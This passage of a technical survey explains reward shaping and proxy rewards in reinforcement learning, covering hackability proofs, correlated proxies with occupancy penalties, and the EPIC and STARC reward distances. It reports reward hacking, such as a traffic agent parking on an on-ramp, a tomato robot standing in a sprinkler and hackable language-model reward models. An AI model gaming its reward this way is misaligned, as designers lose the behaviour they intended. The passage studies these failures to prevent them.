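The constant b also mattered when a neural network estimated the Q-values. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent loses 1 point per step. Setting b close to 1, in line with the theory, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns a point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, setting b to zero or less helped, while a positive b led to scores near zero.

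### A running robot

Jeon and colleagues tested shaping on a much larger problem, in which a simulated humanoid robot with ten controllable leg joints learned to run. The baseline reward measured how well the robot followed speed and turning commands, with penalties for things such as jerky movement and high torque. They added rewards for an upright body, a chosen height and symmetrical legs, either directly or as potentials. They trained ten agents with each version and ten with the baseline reward alone.

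All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. Potential-based shaping gave slightly better returns slightly sooner, but the researchers called the gain marginal. It made a clearer difference to consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

They then multiplied the weight of each extra reward by factors from 0.1 to 10. With large weights, agents trained on direct rewards sacrificed running to earn the extra rewards. Rewarding an upright posture interfered with running especially, because a running body leans and sways. Agents trained with potentials were far less sensitive to the weights. This fits the theory, in which scaling a potential doesn't change the optimal policy, and it saves designers a lot of tuning.

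The experiment did not use the exact formula, however. When the researchers included γ in the shaping reward, training became unstable, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. As they acknowledge, this gives up policy invariance. Müller and Kudenko's analysis suggests why the discount causes trouble. With a positive potential, a small improvement δ earns a negative shaping reward whenever

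$$\delta < \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

At γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 100 loses reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 1.01. The humanoid chose an action 100 times a second, so its posture changed little between steps and most improvements were small.

### How much exploration can advice save?

These experiments don't explain why advice should help much more on some tasks than on others. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. Without advice, even the best general exploration method must visit every state at least once in the worst case. Their algorithm receives a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal values V*. They assume that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for some number β, so βṼ(s) is an upper bound on the value of each state s.

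Suppose an agent can earn 5 by going right, while the ceiling for going left is 4. The algorithm soon stops going left, and it never has to explore the states that lie only in that direction. Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total reward lost over T runs compared with an optimal policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is proportional to

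$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where H is the length of a run, |A| is the number of actions and |S_remain| counts the states that the estimate cannot rule out. Ruling out half the states lowers this term by about 29 percent, and ruling out 99 percent lowers it by 90 percent.

Their simulations were consistent with this. Advice helped a great deal in a maze where the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was no wrong corridor to avoid. Moderate errors in the estimate had little effect, but large errors slowed learning.

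The theorem doesn't apply directly to potential-based shaping, because the algorithm uses the estimate to set the size of its exploration bonuses and to cap its value estimates, and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The result therefore shows how much good advice can help a learner built to use it. A Q-learner given the same advice as a potential might gain less.

### Why designers often do without the guarantee

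Gupta and colleagues write that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and usually craft rewards by hand, as in the system that learned the video game Dota 2. Jeon and colleagues likewise report that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics uses direct rewards. Parr, however, told his students in 2024 that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper.

A designer with a limited training budget may prefer a biased reward that produces a good policy quickly. Potential-based shaping is also difficult to use because its effect depends on starting values that are hard to control in a neural network and on a discount factor that can make training unstable.

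Designers may also want the extra reward to change the learned behaviour. The humanoid's target height was 0.60 metres. It ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential. If the target was only a hint about how to run, missing it was acceptable. But if the robot had to fit under something, height belonged in the task reward rather than in a potential.

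Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form where possible. Converting a direct reward that depends only on the state takes one line of code. A designer who keeps the direct form can still compare the trained policies on the baseline reward alone, as Jeon and colleagues did.

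## When does a proxy reward conflict with the true one?

When the task reward is itself a proxy, the designer has no better reward for evaluating the trained policy. It would therefore help to know before training whether a higher proxy return could come with a lower true return. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined this possibility and proved that it exists for nearly every proxy.

They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ *hackable* if the set of policies under consideration contains some π and π′ with

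$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ is then an improvement by one reward and a setback by the other. If no two policies fit this description, the pair is *unhackable*. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a conflict, so a reward under which all policies tie is unhackable with respect to anything.

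The definition isn't limited to optimal policies, partly because training can change behaviour suddenly. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running creature that learned to cartwheel when its training was better tuned. The cartwheel earned so much more reward than earlier gaits that it broke the simulator.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean any combination of these rooms, including none, so it has eight policies. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

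Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room, written [1, 1, 1], and the designer leaves out the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is safe because a plan that beats another on the proxy can at worst tie with it on the true reward. The plan with the higher proxy reward covers at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and the other plan can make up at most one room by including the kitchen.

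If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

The designer might instead value every room equally, using the proxy [1, 1, 1]. With true values of [1, 1.5, 2], this is safe, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

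Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that a designer can leave details out of a proxy if, together, they matter less than any detail it includes. For a cleaning robot, this can fail when the rooms included in the proxy have similar values. For example, if the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 3, 2.5 and 1, and the proxy omits the kitchen, the omitted room matters less than either of the others. But the proxy value of cleaning the attic alone (3) is higher than that of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (2.5), which has a true value of 3.5. In their appendix, they conclude that there seems to be no simple rule for this robot, and that the designer has to check every pair of plans.

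### Why random choices create conflicts

The safe examples depend on the robot having only eight policies. Suppose the true reward is again [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], but the robot cleans the attic with probability x, cleans the kitchen with probability y, and never cleans the bedroom. Its expected proxy return is x and its expected true return is x + y.

If the probabilities x and y are both 0.5, the proxy return is 0.5 and the true return is 1. Raising x to 0.6 and lowering y to 0.3 increases the proxy return to 0.6 but reduces the true return to 0.9, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

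We can draw the policies as points in a square, with x running across and y running up. Policies with equal proxy returns lie on vertical lines, and policies with equal true returns lie on diagonal lines. The two lines through any point inside the square divide the area around it into four wedges. Moving into two of these wedges raises both returns or lowers both, while moving into the other two raises one and lowers the other. The four deterministic policies are the corners of the square, and moving from one corner to another never raises one return while lowering the other. However, for any policy inside the square, there are always other policies that have a higher proxy return but a lower true return, or the reverse.

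The same argument works in any finite MDP. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, $d^\pi(s, a)$, is how often, with discounting, the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s, a)\,R(s, a)$$

In the corridor from the shaping examples, an agent that starts at position 3 and walks right has an occupancy of 1 for stepping right from position 3 and 0.9 for stepping right from position 4. The rewards for these steps are 0 and 10, so the return is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

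This formula is linear in the occupancy measure, just as x + y is linear in x and y, so policies with equal returns lie on flat surfaces that correspond to the lines in the square. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small adjustments to it can move its occupancy measure in every direction the environment allows. So if the surfaces for two rewards cross, some small adjustment moves the policy into a wedge where the rewards conflict. The surfaces fail to cross only when they are parallel, and because the returns are linear, surfaces that are parallel at one policy are parallel at every policy.

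If two rewards each distinguish between at least some policies, they are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank those policies in the same order. This theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, with no special assumptions about the transitions.

Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that two rewards can avoid conflict only if one of them is constant, but this leaves out pairs that rank policies identically. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward produces such a pair, because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number also produces one. These proxies don't help a designer who wants something simpler than the true reward, because they preserve every distinction it makes between policies.

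The theorem also holds if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, which are the ones a good learning algorithm should find. In the square, a robot that always cleans the attic and never the kitchen earns 1 on both rewards. One that cleans the attic 90 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Both are within 0.1 of the best proxy return, yet the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. The same is true for any margin above zero. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that occasionally explores at random.

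### Simplifying a reward for a limited set of policies

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and doesn't assign them all the same value, as long as at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures.

The proof gradually turns the reward into its own negative. Suppose the attic is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.5, and consider only the policies at the corners of the square. Cleaning both rooms is best, followed by cleaning only the attic, only the kitchen, and neither. As the kitchen's value falls, this ranking stays the same until the value reaches zero, where cleaning both rooms ties with cleaning only the attic, and cleaning only the kitchen ties with cleaning neither. Below zero, the order within each pair reverses. Stopping at zero therefore gives a different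 reward that has ties but no reversals. With finitely many policies, there is always a first tie at which to stop, and the path can avoid rewards that make all policies equal.

Skalse and colleagues call such a reward a *simplification* if its only change to the original ranking is to tie some policies that were ranked differently, while keeping all existing ties. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it treats rooms of different values as equal. The proxy [1, 1, 0] breaks the tie between the bedroom and the kitchen in [1, 1, 1], so it is not a simplification of that reward, even though the pair is unhackable for the eight fixed plans.

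If a reward gives every policy in a finite set a different return, it always has a simplification that keeps some of the differences. If the reward already gives many policies the same return, preserving those ties may make it impossible to add another. In one MDP with two states and two actions, giving three of the four deterministic policies equal returns forces the fourth to have the same return.

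Any finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a designer could in principle look for a proxy that safely simplifies the true reward over that set. But many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually, passing through stochastic policies along the way. The designer would also have to know the true reward to verify that the proxy simplifies it.

### How much can an omission cost?

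The two rewards in a hackable pair might conflict only slightly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify conditions under which the loss of true utility has no limit. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

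One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy covers only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, so that utility is 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the attributes become more balanced, and utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four are 5. But the proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the others at 0. The proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, while utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

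This illustrates their first theorem. If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends at its minimum, because the robot can convert any that remains into an attribute the proxy includes.

How low utility goes depends on those minimums. In a simple case with no minimums, the sum of two attributes x and y can't exceed zero, and utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so each attribute matters less the more of it there is. If x starts low, a robot that maximises only x raises utility at first, from −3.1 at x = −1, y = 1 to −2 when both are zero. Utility then falls to about −148 at x = 5, y = −5, and to below −22,000 at x = 10, y = −10.

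The second theorem guarantees that utility will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer includes, provided that the following assumptions hold:

- The attributes compete for resources. If community well-being cost nothing in revenue, the system would have no reason to reduce it.
- Trade-offs get worse as they continue. Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. One way to ensure this is for the benefit of another unit of an attribute, relative to its cost in resources, to shrink towards zero, with some further conditions on how the attributes combine. If utility in the second example were simply x + y, the robot could exchange y for x forever without doing harm.
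- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. With a floor of −5 for y, the loss in the second example stops at about −148.
- The robot pursues a fixed proxy all the way to its limit.

The last assumption suggests a remedy of changing the proxy as the world changes. In the recommendation example, the designers should promote revenue and engagement at the start, because they are scarce, and stop once all four attributes are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates can keep utility rising, but only if the robot never wastes resources and it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. If the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, switching it off immediately is the only plan with a guaranteed result.

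Alternatively, the robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the robot would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. If the designers can both update the proxy and prevent side effects, the process converges to the best feasible state.

A proxy can also conflict severely with the true reward by rewarding something that the true reward does not. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives an intermediate state a twentieth of the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state.

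### Is hackability too strict a test?

A hackable proxy may be harmless. Suppose the true reward for the three rooms is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0.99]. Over stochastic policies this pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic with probability 0.995 scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen with certainty. But that choice loses only 0.005 of true reward, and a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, as it should. The definition still classes this proxy with the one that rewarded a robot hand for hovering in front of the camera.

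Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. Behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of a conflict, even if training would never produce it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. The proxy would undervalue this, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do it while learning to wash dishes.

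If a simple policy has a high true return and a modest proxy return, the agent may learn it early in training. The designer then sees good behaviour, comes to trust the proxy and keeps training, and the true return falls.

They suggest ignoring conflicts in which the true returns differ by less than some margin, or weighting conflicts by how likely they are to arise during training. The second idea would come closer to what designers want to know, but it requires a theory of which policies a learning algorithm visits, and they offer none.

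Elsewhere in the paper they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee based on the two rewards alone. A designer might still get a guarantee by limiting how far training goes or which policies it can reach. They recommend such limits and advise testing a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

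### Defining a proxy by where it works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that an unhackable proxy has to be practically the same as the true reward, which rules out the proxies people use. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed looks like a sensible reward for self-driving cars meant to reduce congestion, because higher average speeds go with shorter journey times in ordinary traffic.

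A *base policy*, such as a model of how people drive, represents the familiar behaviour. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. The definition excludes absurd choices such as the negative of the true reward. Rewards learned from data can also qualify. If a learned reward's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10 percent of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 0.9.

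Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, a car controlled by the trained policy stopped on a motorway on-ramp and blocked everyone behind it. The average speed rose because traffic on the motorway moved faster, but the drivers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

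Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the correlation had not been tested there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure. They scale occupancy measures to add up to 1, so that returns become average rewards. They measure the departure by the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s, a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s, a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s, a)} - 1\right)$$

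χ² is zero if the new policy visits everything as often as the base policy does. Suppose the base policy spends 1 percent of its time on the ramp. A policy that spends 10 percent there, and reduces everything else in proportion, has a χ² of about 0.8. A policy that spends 50 percent there has a χ² of about 24.

Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the improvements over the base policy in the two returns, each measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

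$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To see why, shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r². This remainder averages zero under the base policy, so the agent can increase that average only by changing where it spends its time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most the square root of (1 − r²)χ². Any further improvement in the proxy must come from the true reward.

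With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. If the agent had to move as far as χ² = 4 for the same proxy improvement, the bound would be −0.25, so the true return could fall. A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee. With r = 0.3 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed true improvement is at most about 0.15.

The new guarantee is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. If the base policy gives every action some chance, the policies near it still include pairs that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The guarantee compares each policy only with the base policy, so training can move from a better policy to a worse one without violating it.

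### Why action probabilities are a poor measure of change

Developers of language models already penalised departures from a base policy when they trained on human feedback, but they usually measured those departures by comparing action probabilities. In tasks with many steps, a small change in those probabilities can add up to a large change in how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving to a bad state that it can't leave. At γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance rises to 2 percent, the agent's choices look almost the same, but its share of time in the good state falls to about a third.

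Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true return. For any penalty in a broad family, and any correlation below 1, they construct an MDP in which some policy does better on the penalised proxy and worse on the true reward. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to save money, eventually took blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

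The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that produces one response to a prompt, because the response is the only action and does not affect which prompt comes next. The choice of divergence still matters. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it grows more slowly than χ² for unusual behaviour. In the on-ramp example, going from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the KL divergence by about 11 and χ² by about 30.

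### Results in five environments

The researchers tested the penalties on traffic, insulin control, a simulated pandemic, a language model and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy left out the political downside of restrictions. The insulin proxy prioritized the drug's price, whereas the true reward measured the patient's health. The robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes appear watered. For the language model, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one was the proxy.

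The base policies included imitations of a standard model of human driving, of an insulin controller, and of pandemic measures, some from real governments. In every environment, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

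| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

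The occupancy penalty was the better of the two penalties in all four environments where they differ. In traffic and insulin control, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic, it achieved only about 11 percent, because staying close to a mediocre base policy limits improvement. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between runs under KL. The researchers didn't train the language model on the large reward model as an upper limit, because they found that that model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

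The results also depend on how the penalty is defined. A version that compared only the states visited, ignoring actions, did better in the pandemic at −10.68 but barely improved on the base policy in traffic, at −2.18. Because occupancy measures are hard to calculate in large environments, the researchers estimated them with a second neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

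The method would be harder for a designer to use than it looks from the table, because the right penalty strength depends on r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true return for each method. They found that the occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who has to guess is more likely to choose a reasonable one. But the agent can still hack the reward if the penalty is too weak, and it stays at the base policy if the penalty is too strong. They also prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

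## How much harm can a small error in the reward do?

A designer who can't rule out a conflict between the proxy and the true reward might still hope that a small error does only a little harm. That hope is justified if the error is small at every step. Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than ε on any step. Over a whole run, the discounted differences then add up to at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

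so the proxy return and the true return of any policy differ by no more than this. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the proxy. Then

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) \le J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le J_{\text{proxy}}(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than $\hat\pi$. The true return of $\hat\pi$ is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ) below the optimum. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version, using an argument similar to one Singh and Yee published in 1994.

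If the proxy reward is never off by more than ε = 0.01 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, the loss in true return is at most 2. This looks small, since returns can be as high as 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound can't be tightened, because a loss of exactly 2 is possible. Suppose an agent must choose between two options with true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and the proxy is 0.01 too low for the better option and 0.01 too high for the worse one. Both options then have a proxy reward of 0.50, and an agent that picks the worse one gets a true return of 49 instead of 51.

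Many tasks have much less than 100 points at stake, though. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for reaching an address 100 steps away, which ends the run, and no other reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from the delivery is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the proxy also gives 0.01 for every step the robot spends beside its charger, the proxy return from staying there forever is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The robot therefore never sets off and loses all of the available true return, even though the error is only 0.01 per step and the loss is well below the limit of 2.

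The loss can also jump as the error grows. In the corridor, a bonus for stepping right did no harm until it reached about 2.68, when an agent next to the goal turned back and lost all 10 points. For an error of that size, the formula puts the maximum loss at about 54, which is more than an agent can earn in the corridor, so the designer couldn't have used it to foresee the loss.

### Accurate on average

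The bound also requires a limit on the error at every step, which designers rarely have for a reward learned from data. They can test the learned reward on examples held back from training, but this only measures its average error on those examples.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner's true reward is 0.5 for each step it spends cleaning the floor and 0 for each step it spends behind the sofa. The learned reward is correct for the floor but gives 1 per step behind the sofa. In the data, the vacuum was behind the sofa for one step in 10,000, so the average error is 0.0001. If the error had been at most 0.0001 at every step, the loss in true return at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would have been at most 0.02. But a vacuum trained on this reward drives behind the sofa and stays there. Its return is 100 under the learned reward and 0 under the true reward, when it could have earned a true return of 50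 by cleaning.

Gleave and colleagues' version of the bound accounts for this. It limits the loss to

$$\frac{2K}{1 - \gamma} \times \text{average error}$$

where K compares the behaviour of the two optimal policies, one for each reward, with the data. Neither policy may ever be more than K times as likely to take a given step as the data are to contain it. The trained vacuum spends all its time in a place that makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, so K is 10,000 and the limit is 200. That is more than the vacuum could possibly lose. Collecting a million more steps from the same source would leave K unchanged.

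In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to judging a learned reward on a test set. The test can only show that the reward is accurate on the distribution the examples came from, and optimising the reward changes that distribution. Training favours whatever the learned reward overrates, so a mistake behind the sofa matters more than its share of the data suggests. If the learned reward had instead been too low there, the vacuum would have stayed on the floor and the error would have done no harm.

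Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind to test their method for comparing rewards. In a simulated maze, an agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reached the spot, and an expert heading for the goal was even less likely to go there.

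By the paper's distance measure, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward on data from random exploration, closer than a reward fitted directly to correct labels, at 0.036. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the fitted reward and −5.2 for the true one. On the expert's data, Mirage's distance was just 0.00005. It was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, because the expert moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves took it off the path to the goal.

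Mirage was designed to mislead, but two rewards learned in the same maze failed in a similar way unintentionally. They were learned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside the rewards did well, with true returns of about −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of about −27 and −31. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took but not for the different steps a new learner tried.

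### How far apart are two rewards?

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, even with complete data. Multiplying a reward by a thousand can change its values greatly but keeps the ranking of policies the same, while flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking.

A designer could instead train a policy on the learned reward and score it on the true one. But this takes a lot of computation, and a bad score could result from the learning algorithm rather than the learned reward. A policy can also score well when the learned reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B. More data of the same kind may not correct such an error, because several reward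 functions can fit even unlimited data equally well, as Skalse and colleagues note in their paper on invariance.

Gleave and colleagues proposed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which removes harmless differences between two rewards before comparing them. It starts with potential-based shaping, replacing each reward by

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big]$$

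where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The correction adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one, and subtracts the discounted average over all steps.

The corridor's potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 shows how this works, if we leave out the goal and draw the four positions with equal probability. Stepping right from position 2 earns a shaping reward of 2.4. The average shaping reward for leaving position 3 is −1.95, for leaving position 2 it is 1.05, and over all steps it is −0.45. The correction is therefore

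$$0.9 \times (-1.95) - 1.05 - 0.9 \times (-0.45) = -2.4$$

which cancels the shaping exactly.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of steps, and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2}$. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so scale doesn't affect the distance either. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

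The correction draws the old and new states independently, so it includes steps that can't happen, such as a jump from position 3 to position 1. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included these steps because they might become possible when the environment changes. In one of their small grids, two rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds but different ones if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but training an agent only in the grid where every move succeeds could have suggested that they were equivalent.

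Impossible steps are a problem for a learned reward, however, because nothing in the training data shows what they should be worth. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for relying on these inaccurate values and proposes a correction that accounts for the environment's transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that cover few of the possible steps, and still treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent.

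### Which distance limits the loss?

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising a reward $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ costs at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the reward and K compares the policies with the data, as before. K can be enormous. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, if the comparison gives every conceivable step equal weight, it can be as high as 40,000. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of typical size 1, the EPIC distance would then have to be below about 0.0000016 to guarantee a loss of less than 100.

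Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this limit depends on the size of the reward, while the designer cares about the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. A true reward can contain huge numbers for steps that never happen, even if the best and worst policies differ by only 1 point. Losing that point is the worst possible outcome, but it looks negligible next to the size of the reward. They prove that a small EPIC distance does not limit the loss relative to the difference between the best and worst returns.

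Their alternative is a family of distances called *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), which removes one more harmless difference. STARC ignores changes that average out over the places a step might lead, like the adjustment to the vacuum's reward at the rug, while EPIC counts them as differences. One way to calculate a STARC distance is to fix any policy π and replace each reward by

$$c(R)(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

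This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π all along. Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so it doesn't change the difference between them. Averaging over the next state S′ removes changes like the one at the rug. The calculation then divides each corrected reward by its size to remove scale and measures how far apart the results are.

Suppose $R_2$ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. For any STARC distance d, the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

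$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot d(R_1, R_2) \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)$$

for some constant U. This covers any change of policy that the proxy doesn't count as worse, whereas Gleave and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies. There is also a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant, that some change of policy always reaches. If a STARC distance is large, a costly mistake therefore exists, though training may not make it.

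| | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores shaping and positive rescaling | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores changes that average out over the next state | No | Yes |
| Depends on the environment's transitions | No | Yes |
| Limits the loss relative to the size of the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Limits the loss relative to the best and worst returns | No | Yes |
| Is zero exactly when two rewards rank policies alike | No | Yes |

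Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance between rewards can give a lower limit on harm in every environment. If actions have no effect, for instance, all policies earn the same and no reward can do harm. STARC avoids this problem because each of its distances is specific to one environment, and where actions have no effect, the distance between any two rewards is zero. However, a small STARC distance in one environment does not guarantee little harm in another.

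Every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the two rewards, measured after removing the differences that can't affect how they rank policies. In the example of the vacuum and the sofa, the learned reward has an average error of only 0.0001, but the angle is 180 degrees, the largest possible, because the learned reward ranks the two places in the wrong order.

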